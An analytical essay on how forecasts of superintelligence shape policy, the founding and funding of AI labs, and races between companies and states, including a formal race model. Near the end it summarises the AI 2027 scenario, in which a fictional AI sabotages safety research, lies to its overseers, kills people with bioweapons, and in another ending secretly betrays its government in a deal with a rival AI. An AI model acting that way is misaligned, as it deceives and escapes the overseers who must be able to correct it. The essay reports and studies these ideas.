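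Barkett's main concern is "foreclosure", meaning that readers stop imagining futures that a vision leaves out. Amodei acknowledges that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with", and he invites experts in biology, economics and international relations to write a better one, but not the people in poor countries whose lives he hopes to improve. He also expects that AI will eventually do most work so cheaply that the present economy no longer makes sense, and that society will then need a broad conversation about how to organise a new one. By then, people who would have preferred not to develop the technology could no longer choose that.

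### Superintelligence as destiny

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, raises a related objection to the wider debate about AGI. It argues that people gradually move from supposing that AGI may arrive to planning everything else around its arrival. AGI then limits every other policy choice, when governments should treat it as an outcome they can promote or avoid. The public discusses how to align a superintelligence, or make it pursue human goals, and spends less time on which AI systems it wants, who should build them and under what rules.

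Their point about the environment illustrates this. When an interviewer asked Hassabis in 2025 about AI's energy use, he replied that AI's benefits, even for the climate alone, would far outweigh the energy it needed. He may be right, but residents who fear that a data centre will use up their water must now weigh a measurable local harm against a global benefit that nobody can yet measure.

Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic that some philosophers use to rank existential risk above other problems. If the future could hold a quadrillion people, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a billion lives, which outweighs any violation of people's rights today. The probabilities come from asking experts about an event without precedent, so they are much less reliable than the frequencies an insurer uses. This is a good reason not to set policy by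 such a calculation, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. The case for taking the danger seriously also doesn't depend on counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

Müller and Spielkamp's accusation of determinism fits some of their targets better than others. It fits Sam Altman, who wrote that superintelligence might take longer than "a few thousand days" (quoted in Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*) but that he was confident of getting there. It doesn't fit the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom they quote as saying that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt". That is a conditional forecast based on trends that readers can dispute. The accusation also doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky,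 whom they count as a determinist, because he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a halt to AI development.

### How a claim of inevitability affects safety

Suppose a company is deciding whether to refuse to build a dangerous system. Refusing would cost it an amount B in lost revenue and influence. It would also lower the chance that anyone builds the system by d, and the system would do harm H. If the company cares about the harm, it should refuse when

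d · H > B.

If the company's leaders believe that someone will certainly build the system anyway, they set d to zero, and refusing looks pointless however large H is. A claim of inevitability can therefore persuade even people who believe the system might kill everyone that they should be the ones to build it.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can also make itself true when several companies share it. Suppose five companies would all prefer that nobody build the system, but each would rather build it than let a rival do so. None of them builds it if they all expect restraint, but they all try if they expect someone to build it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's equation, ŷ = R(ŷ), a predicted chance of 0 and a predicted chance of 1 can therefore both come true. A prominent executive who announces that the technology is inevitable makes it more likely that all five will try.

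Amodei recognises this mechanism when the prediction is gloomy. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yet Amodei's essay also describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". He could answer that market forces may bring about powerful AI whatever anyone believes, whereas doom depends on whether people try to prevent it.

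That answer is plausible for a single company, since its rivals might well carry on without it. It is much less plausible for all the companies together, or for governments that can forbid what companies want to do. Amodei's own essay offers nuclear power and supersonic flight as evidence against it, since both worked but had far less impact than they might have had, because of regulation or misplaced fears. AI may be harder to hold back, since it promises larger profits and military advantages. But "difficult to stop" is a weaker claim than "inevitable", and it makes it reasonable to ask what stopping or slowing AI would take.

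Delay can be useful even if an AI system is certain to arrive. If the system will arrive in five years with no restraint and in eight with some, restraint gives safety researchers three more years. Altman's version of the inevitability claim allows for delay, because he admits that superintelligence may take longer than he expects.

A belief in inevitability can also help safety. Amodei says he concentrates on AI's risks because most of the benefits will probably come anyway, while "our actions can greatly change" the likelihood of the risks. Someone who accepts this has a reason to work on safety instead of speeding AI up. But the belief also weakens the case for restraint, so its overall effect depends on how well the safety work goes. Little may be lost if researchers learn to control very capable systems in time. If they don't, the belief will have discouraged the restraint that was needed.

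### Whether it matters who makes a prediction

In "Know Thy Futurist" (Boston Review, October 2017), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists into four groups by whether they believed in a singularity and whether they worried about the future. The unworried believers, such as Kurzweil, were in her account mostly rich men who assumed that a system that worked for them must be good. The worried believers tried to estimate the odds that machines would turn against people. The unworried non-believers sold optimism to corporate audiences and repeated their predictions until people took them for granted. O'Neil placed herself among the worried non-believers, whom she described as mostly women, gay men and people of colour. They studied algorithms that already screened out job applicants and led judges to impose longer sentences. She expected a political struggle over "whose narrative of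 the future we should fight for".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered O'Neil in his Slate Star Codex post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He complained that she had described the futurists' wealth, race and sex in detail without giving any reason to think that a singularity would or would not happen. He was also appalled by her claim that the average person would see no difference between a singularity and today's automated decisions. He pointed out that the average person will be dead if a singularity goes badly.

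Alexander is right on both points. A prediction doesn't become false because a rich man made it. But he treats O'Neil's essay as a failed attempt to predict the future, when much of it is about whose problems get attention. Her point that some people assume what works for them is good is an argument about values. Someone who has never been rejected by an algorithm may correctly predict what algorithms will do and still misjudge whether other people should welcome it.

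A forecaster's interests also matter to readers who can't check the reasoning for themselves and have to decide how far to trust the person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much they matter:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by some date. An independent expert would predict its arrival by then 80% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that expert's prediction should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. A chief executive with a motive to predict AGI might do so 90% of the time in either case. The executive's prediction should leave the estimate at 20%, because it is not evidence for or against AGI arriving by then. To learn more, the reader needs evidence the executive can't so easily influence,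 such as independent tests of AI systems.

### Warnings and the public's choice

Warnings seem more trustworthy than promises, because an executive who calls his own product dangerous appears to be speaking against his interests. Critics doubt this. O'Neil mentioned the suspicion that Musk warned of hostile machines in order to sell his services as a mediator. Müller and Spielkamp argue that warnings of extinction cost companies nothing, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. They overlook what governments might do in the meantime. If a warning leads to strict rules, the company starts paying for it long before anyone learns whether it was correct. (They also argue that such warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms, which is the distraction hypothesis.)

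Warnings can also let the public take part in a decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote his 2026 essay partly to "provoke a public debate", and he said his optimism depended on AI leaders and governments being candid with people. Had he kept his fears inside Anthropic, the company would have had the same power over the technology, and the public would have known less without gaining any authority.

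A warning gives the public more choice when it includes specific proposals. If an executive says only that powerful AI is coming and will be dangerous, the public can do little except worry or trust the company. If he also says what tests a system should pass before release, and what should happen if it fails, legislators can accept, reject or tighten the proposal. Barkett similarly proposes subjecting the companies' visions to public forums that identify the points at which development could still go another way. Barkett wants companies to take part as businesses with their own interests, on equal terms with everyone else who has a stake.

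Barkett admits that such forums would face an unusual difficulty, because even the developers don't know exactly what their systems will be able to do. The public can't weigh costs and benefits that nobody can specify, but it can still decide how much risk to accept, much as a town can choose how high to build its flood wall without knowing when the next big storm will come.

The objection about authority holds even if the visionaries turn out to be right about everything. Suppose everyone agreed that a new system had a 2% chance of killing all humans and a 50% chance of curing most cancers. A cancer patient with a year to live might want a company to build it, and the parents of a healthy child might not. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement, and the company's chief executive has no more right to settle it than they do.

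## How predictions of superintelligence brought in founders, money and safety researchers

Executives who now make predictions about everyone's future were once readers of such predictions. In a tweet of 3 February 2023, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for about twenty years that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's writing drew people into safety research as well as into building AGI.

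### How a vision recruits people

Predictions of superintelligence make working on AI seem more important. A programmer who expects AI to become useful office software will compare an AI job with other jobs on pay and interest. If she expects AI to end disease or end humanity, she has a reason to give up a better-paid job to build it or make it safe. People who share such an unusual belief look for one another at conferences and on online forums, where founders can meet investors. An investor may fund a company long before it has a product, because even a small chance of owning part of such a technology could be worth a great deal. Donors reason in the same way about a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

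A prediction that most people find absurd can help a company recruit. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's recollection that in 2014 people were "afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI effort. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), he said that OpenAI's pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI", and that this was heretical enough to put off 99% of people and leave only the talented, original ones. The pitch must have favoured people who believed in AGI. It is harder to know whether they were also the most talented, because heretical ideas also attract cranks, and journalists seldom interview founders who made such pitches and hired poorly.

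### From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build AGI. According to *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile reprinted by DT Next, he left school after eighth grade because of poor health, taught himself computer science and joined an online group of futurists called the Extropians. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew him as a teenager, had the impression that Yudkowsky thought nobody else was smart enough to build AGI. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He believed then that a superintelligence would be more moral than people because intelligence and morality went together, a belief that gives anyone who holds it a strong reason to hurry.

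The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and received donations from the investor Peter Thiel. DT Next reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman launched that November. Thiel became its first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014.

Yudkowsky's introduction and the investment by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, are both documented, but the claim that DeepMind would have failed without them is an inference. Its founders already wanted to build advanced AI, so they needed Yudkowsky for access to money, though Legg knew his ideas by then and had commented on one of his essays. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, who championed the investment when most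 people considered AI a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to back improbable ideas in general, so the firm might have funded DeepMind without caring about the singularity. Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to work on AI risk, also invested, but he skipped the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

A shared interest in the singularity gave the two sides a reason to meet. Without it, a former game designer in London would have had no obvious way to reach a Californian who might invest.

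### The founding of OpenAI

Yudkowsky's work on a runaway intelligence explosion influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

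Altman had decided that nobody could prevent AGI, so the only question left was who should build it. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". By November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity.

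The emails show a fear of AI and a distrust of Google, but not where the fear came from. The 2015 emails mention neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence must have come through his writing. Altman tweeted that there was such an influence, and he had no need to share the credit. But he wrote this more than seven years after the founding, and he may have wanted to annoy Yudkowsky, who campaigns against AGI, by saying he had done the most to speed it up. It is credible that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI, but not that he did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, given how much the researchers who made neural networks work had contributed.

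Musk gave similar motives in court in April 2026. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports his testimony that AI "could also kill us all" and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Musk and Altman have both said they wanted to develop AGI safely for everyone's benefit, and each accuses the other of trying to control it. The judge remarked that Musk was creating his own AI company despite the risks he described. A jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted than their statements at the trial, because the founders wrote the emails before they fell out.

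OpenAI's founders knew their mission would help them hire. Musk called attracting top talent the "whole point" of the launch announcement. He insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He later testified that he gave $38 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Ilya Sutskever, the researcher they most wanted from Google, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

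The salaries in the emails give some idea of what the mission was worth to recruits. A researcher will join if

w + m > w′,

where w is the pay on offer, w′ is the best rival offer, and m is the value in money that he puts on the mission and on anything else he prefers about the job. In February 2016 members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman ran. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Even if the stock was worth as much as the salary, m must have been about $700,000 a year for him. Not all of that was due to the vision, because m also includes the chance to work with Sutskever and to publish freely.

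Despite its mission, OpenAI still had to compete on pay. The day after the launch, it raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to ignore all counteroffers. A candidate who earned $800,000 at Facebook hesitated over the pay cut, and Musk told his colleagues to raise their offers.

The founders' memories are less reliable than these figures. Altman and Musk each seem to remember mainly their own part in recruiting Sutskever. Altman says he "stalked" Sutskever to persuade him to join, while Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever himself and that Page never spoke to Musk again. In the emails of 11 December 2015, Musk asks whether Sutskever has given "a solid yes" and Altman answers that Sutskever has just given his word.

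### How a reason to hurry became a reason to stop

Yudkowsky changed his mind about building AGI quickly over several years, long before OpenAI existed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design an AI would need to be benevolent and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's, but he still meant to build it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he portrays himself in 2001 as giving ground gradually, finding new justifications for the same plan and never saying outright that he had been wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates a turning point to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done. He also recalls that when he had more or less persuaded another would-be AGI builder to take the problem seriously, the man cried out that he had almost destroyed the world.

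Two arguments now support his pessimism. The first, which he calls "orthogonality", is that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI doesn't become kinder as it becomes cleverer. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that a powerful AI may harm people in pursuit of almost any goal, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and no one interfering. *Rationality Reading Group*, a set of summaries of his essays, traces his early mistake to a childhood in which people rewarded him for believing that intelligence mattered more than experience or wisdom.

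He still expected superintelligence to arrive and transform everything, and had changed his mind only about whether a smarter machine would be a better one. Someone who shared the rest of his vision could easily reject that change, or accept it and decide that a careful person should build the machine before a careless one did. This helps explain how a writer who came to oppose AGI could inspire people to start AGI companies.

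### Safety careers and safety money

For years few AI researchers paid attention to warnings about superintelligence. A speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom voiced concern, while people in the field either weren't thinking about the subject or worried that such talk would hurt their funding. The two groups rarely spoke, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, brought members of both together in Puerto Rico. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for grants to safety researchers.

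Others came to the subject through fiction. In 2010 Yudkowsky began serialising *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel of more than 600,000 words meant to teach readers his ideas about reasoning. According to the Times profile, its writer routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, somewhat sheepishly, that the book inspired their choice of career. Some of Yudkowsky's young followers went to work for his institute, and others joined companies such as OpenAI and Google.

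Jan Leike took a more academic route. After a doctorate in machine learning, he spent six months at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and then did safety research at DeepMind. He later co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" project, which aimed to make superintelligent systems pursue human goals, and joined Anthropic in May 2024. His career shows that the people this vision drew to safety research often work at the same companies as those it drew to building AGI, and that companies founded to build AGI pay for much of the safety research.

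These stories can't show whether the vision helped safety on balance, and neither can a survey that asks safety researchers how they entered the field. Suppose 100 people read a book about superintelligence, and 5 then go into safety, 10 take jobs making AI more powerful and 85 do neither. A survey of safety researchers would include the 5 but miss the 10. A better survey would ask both groups what they read and what they would have done if they hadn't read it, though answers to the second question would be partly guesswork.

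Predictions of superintelligence also drew in donors. Alton's *The end is nigh* describes Yudkowsky as a key thinker behind effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Donors close to the movement became important funders of safety research, but some of their money went to AI developers. In 2017, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI.

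Investors have since put in far more than donors. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Two months later, Belsunces Gonçalves notes, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a thousand times as much, in a single funding round. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out other donors, governments and AI companies' own safety teams. AI companies also spend much of their money on chips and data centres, which safety researchers need in smaller quantities. Still, $400 million, ten times what Open Philanthropy expected to spend, would have been only 1% of OpenAI's round.

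### How uncertainty keeps investors interested

Ordinary hype tends to end in disappointment once people see what the product can do. Belsunces Gonçalves attributes AGI's lasting appeal to uncertainty about what counts as AGI, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. He contrasts such open-ended technologies with narrow ones like insulin, whose promoters find it hard to recover from a failure. AGI's promoters can turn to another use or a later date. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. AGI therefore seems close enough to justify investing now, but too far off for anyone to say yet that the promise has been broken.

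Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists speculate ethically as well as financially. An investor who believes that AI could save or destroy humanity can regard a risky investment as a duty. Founders can therefore also raise money by warning about AI, as OpenAI's did when they asked people to fund a safer alternative to Google.

Some of this persistence can be explained without deception, because a venture capitalist can lose only what she invests but can gain many times that amount. If there is a chance p that AGI arrives and makes her share worth V, the share is worth p · V today, ignoring the delay. With p at 1% and V at $1 billion, a share she bought for $2 million is worth $10 million. If a disappointing year halves p, it is still worth $5 million. It is worth less than she paid only if p falls below 0.2%, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.2% chance of something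 that has never happened. The larger the promised payoff, the more bad news it takes to deter investors.

The theory of deep hype is better developed than the evidence for it. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on public statements by AGI's promoters and on earlier scholarship, and doesn't show what investors believed or whether they would have invested less in a better-defined technology. He also mentions a competing explanation, that investors had seen results. A 2020 OpenAI paper suggested that language models improved as they grew, and ChatGPT's success strengthened the case. His account fits Thiel's investment in 2010 better than Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, because Thiel had little to judge except a vision and its founders, whereas Microsoft could see that millions of people were using ChatGPT.

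One of his own examples also shows that investors can define AGI more precisely when they need to. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a strange definition of intelligence but one that can be checked against financial accounts.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Companies would have had good commercial reasons to develop AI even if nobody had predicted superintelligence. Facebook and Google could profit from better search, translation and advertising, and by early 2016 they were already paying high salaries to people who could build neural networks. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, after testing it on machine translation.

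OpenAI's founders also didn't start with a plan to build ever larger models. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that massive clusters of computers would help but mattered less. The vision of superintelligence had brought together people who would later bet on scale, but it did not specify that approach. Still, a laboratory looking for general intelligence had more reason than an advertising company to spend a fortune on a program that predicts the next word. The vision probably made large language models arrive earlier, more plausibly by a few years than by a few decades, given how much OpenAI's rivals were already spending.

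Musk now says that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He is hardly neutral about OpenAI, but this admission also reflects badly on him.

Commercial motives would also have led to some safety research, since customers don't want a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults them. But in 2001 no company had a commercial reason to study how people could control a machine smarter than its makers. Good had raised that problem in the 1960s and Vinge in 1993, yet the Times profile credits Yudkowsky with more or less inventing the field. Someone else would probably have taken up the problem once AI systems became impressive, but that could easily have been ten or fifteen years later.

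If so, the vision moved both dates forward. Let b be the number of years by which it brought forward the start of safety research, and a the number by which it brought forward dangerous AI. Researchers then have b − a more years to prepare. With b at 15 and a at 5, they gain ten years. But early years are worth less than late ones. In the 2000s the subject consisted of abstract arguments among internet futurists, who had no system like today's to study, whereas researchers can now test their ideas on working models. If an early year is worth a fraction v of a late one, the gain is

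v · b − a,

and with the same numbers the vision helped only if v is more than a third. Nobody has measured v, and people who value theory will put it higher than people who trust only experiments.

Some defenders of DeepMind and OpenAI argue that if AGI was coming anyway, it is better for people who have thought about its dangers to lead the field than for a trading firm or a company that cares only about profit. Yudkowsky rejects this, telling the Times that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack", but that it made no difference and every AI company should be shut down. His opponents need to show that founders who fear AI will act more cautiously than other founders when a rival is about to overtake them.

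## How predictions of decisive power affect competition between companies and states

Founders who fear AI may still become less careful when a rival is about to overtake them, depending partly on what they think would happen if they lost. A company that expects only to sell fewer chatbots if it loses can let a competitor go first. Many predictions of superintelligence imply a much worse outcome for the loser. If a machine can design a better machine, as Good argued, a company or country with a lead of a few months might make that lead permanent and gain decisive power over everyone else. People who believe this have a reason to skip a safety test that would take a few months, even if they also believe the technology could kill them.

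### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

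A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and both choose the same s. Each then wins half the time. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. The chance that its rival was ahead by less than ε is about ε/μ, so the cut raises the team's chance of winning by that much. Whoever wins, the AI works with probability s, and the team is better off by e if a working AI belongs to it and not to its rival. The cut is therefore worth

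ε · s · e/μ.

But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. Both teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. That happens when s · e/μ = 1/2, or

s = μ/(2e).

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. The result agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for n teams, s = μ/(ne).

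With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, both teams take every precaution and no disaster happens. If the teams dread each other's victory more, so that e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%, even though the technology is the same. With five teams and e still at 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

A small μ also makes the race more dangerous, because when the teams differ little in capability, a team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than its rival. As μ approaches 0, the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards methods in which taking risks brings little advantage. They are more hopeful about lowering e by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

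### When the teams know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. When its lead is Δ, it chooses

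s = Δ/e,

again capped at 1. Any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. AI companies now publish test scores with their new models, so each has a fair idea of how far ahead or behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement, so it would not necessarily help.

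### How visions of power and of extinction pull in opposite directions

The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that every gain in safety slows a team by the same amount, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that no government intervenes. Real companies can lose a lead and regain it, and some safety work makes a product more useful to customers. The model's percentages are therefore not estimates of the real danger. The model does show that teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, even if none of them is reckless or stupid.

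The model can also show how a vision of the future might change the teams' behaviour, because e depends on what they believe. Let W be the value a team puts on winning, L the value it puts on its rival's success, and D the value it puts on a disaster. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use,

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

Suppose a team's leaders put W at 100, L at 20 and D at 0, perhaps because they think of a disaster as a failed project. Then e is 0.8, and if two such teams compete with μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 37.5%. If both teams' leaders come to believe that a disaster would mean human extinction and lower D to −100, e falls to 0.4 and both teams choose complete safety.

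A prediction that the winner will dominate everyone encourages haste because it makes losing the race look worse, while a prediction of extinction encourages caution because it makes a disaster look worse. Most visions of superintelligence include both predictions, so their effect on a race depends on which one the competitors find more convincing.

The teams also have to believe that cutting corners is dangerous. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, both teams would normally choose complete safety. But suppose both wrongly believe the chance of disaster is (1 − s)/2, half its true value. Lowering safety by ε then appears to add ε(1 + s)/4 to a team's expected payoff and subtract only ε/4, so both keep cutting until s reaches 0. Disaster is then certain, though both teams believe the risk is 50%. An accurate warning could prevent this, even if it also made the prize look larger.

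### Talk of a race

Enmity also depends on how people talk about their rivals. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from those of the "race" narrative. They suggest that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They don't claim that the race is only a narrative. By 2018 companies were competing for a limited pool of skilled researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to find other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI, to encourage cooperation.

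The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) similarly argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the perception of a race was more dangerous for a country than falling behind, because it would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems. CNAS also said there was no need to fear a robot uprising, so a person can worry about an AI race without believing in superintelligence.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, talk of a race can do harm by presenting a competitor as an enemy, which raises e (the enmity between teams), or by making a rival seem closer than it is. If a company has a six-month lead but its leaders believe it is three months, they will take half the precautions they have time for, and their rushing will give their rival a good reason to rush too.

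### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, brought this kind of race to a very large audience. It describes, month by month, how AI advances from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The AI Futures Project reports that almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

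In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research. China brings its best researchers together in a group led by a company called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks. By September a newer model, Agent-4, is making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week.

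OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. For example, Agent-4 does better at some safety research when its overseers add random noise to it, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's leaders fear that if they pause alone, China will gain the lead, "and with it, control over the future". After an employee leaks the safety team's memo to the press, a committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do. The story then splits into two endings.

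In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI. It wrongly believes it has made the AI safe, as Kokotajlo explained in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. In 2030 an AI that finds people a nuisance releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarised the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) as the one where everyone dies because the United States cares too much about beating China.

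In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain's researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They replace it with a model whose reasoning people can read, though it speeds up research only 20-fold instead of 70-fold. China doesn't slow down, and by December it has caught up. But the president has forced the five next-largest American AI projects to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain now has five times as much as DeepCent and regains the lead. DeepCent has rushed its safety work, and in 2028 its AI secretly betrays the Chinese government in a deal with the American AI, which remains loyal. In 2030, protesters bring democracy to China with the help of AI.

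Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe the scenario as a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation". They do say slowing down is better than racing, though they would not choose many of the other steps in either ending.

### Two ways to read the scenario

A reader can take *AI 2027* as a warning against racing, because everyone dies in the ending where the Americans refuse to slow down. China's government also loses its AI's loyalty by hurrying. But a reader can also conclude that America should get as far ahead as possible, since OpenBrain survives its pause only because it can take over its competitors' computers. The formula s = Δ/e supports the same conclusion, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. This advice works for only one country, because if the United States and China both try to get far ahead, neither gains a safe lead and both use up the time they needed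 for safety.

Some readers doubted that the lead would exist. The AI Futures Project reported that many people were sceptical of its prediction that the United States would beat China. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that the story had a single dominant American company, whereas he expected several competitors. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he called the race ending the only realistic one and said the slowdown ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. By the same formula, a leader whose margin shrinks from two months to one can do half as much safety work.

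### What the vice president said

Rodriguez and Cox note that JD Vance, the American vice president, read the scenario. In a 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

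The blogger SE Gyges took this as proof that the scenario had failed. In Gyges's view, most readers saw a thriller about beating China, because the arms race drives the plot and only the American AI turns out to be safe, so safety and American victory look like the same goal. Gyges argued that officials who have to choose between a pause and losing to China will always reject the pause.

Another reader replied that Gyges was blaming the scenario for an attitude American officials already had. They had competed with China for more than a decade and usually approached any new technology by asking how to stay ahead. Given this, the reader saw it as a considerable achievement that the vice president did not dismiss a pause and sensibly asked whether China would pause too.

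The reply is right about the background, but it gives too much weight to Vance's answer. Douthat raised the idea of a pause, and a politician who answers "I don't know" hasn't necessarily given the idea serious thought. Nobody can say how Vance would have answered if he had never read the scenario. His use of "enslaved" fits Gyges's reading better, because someone who expects slavery under a rival's AI puts e close to 1.

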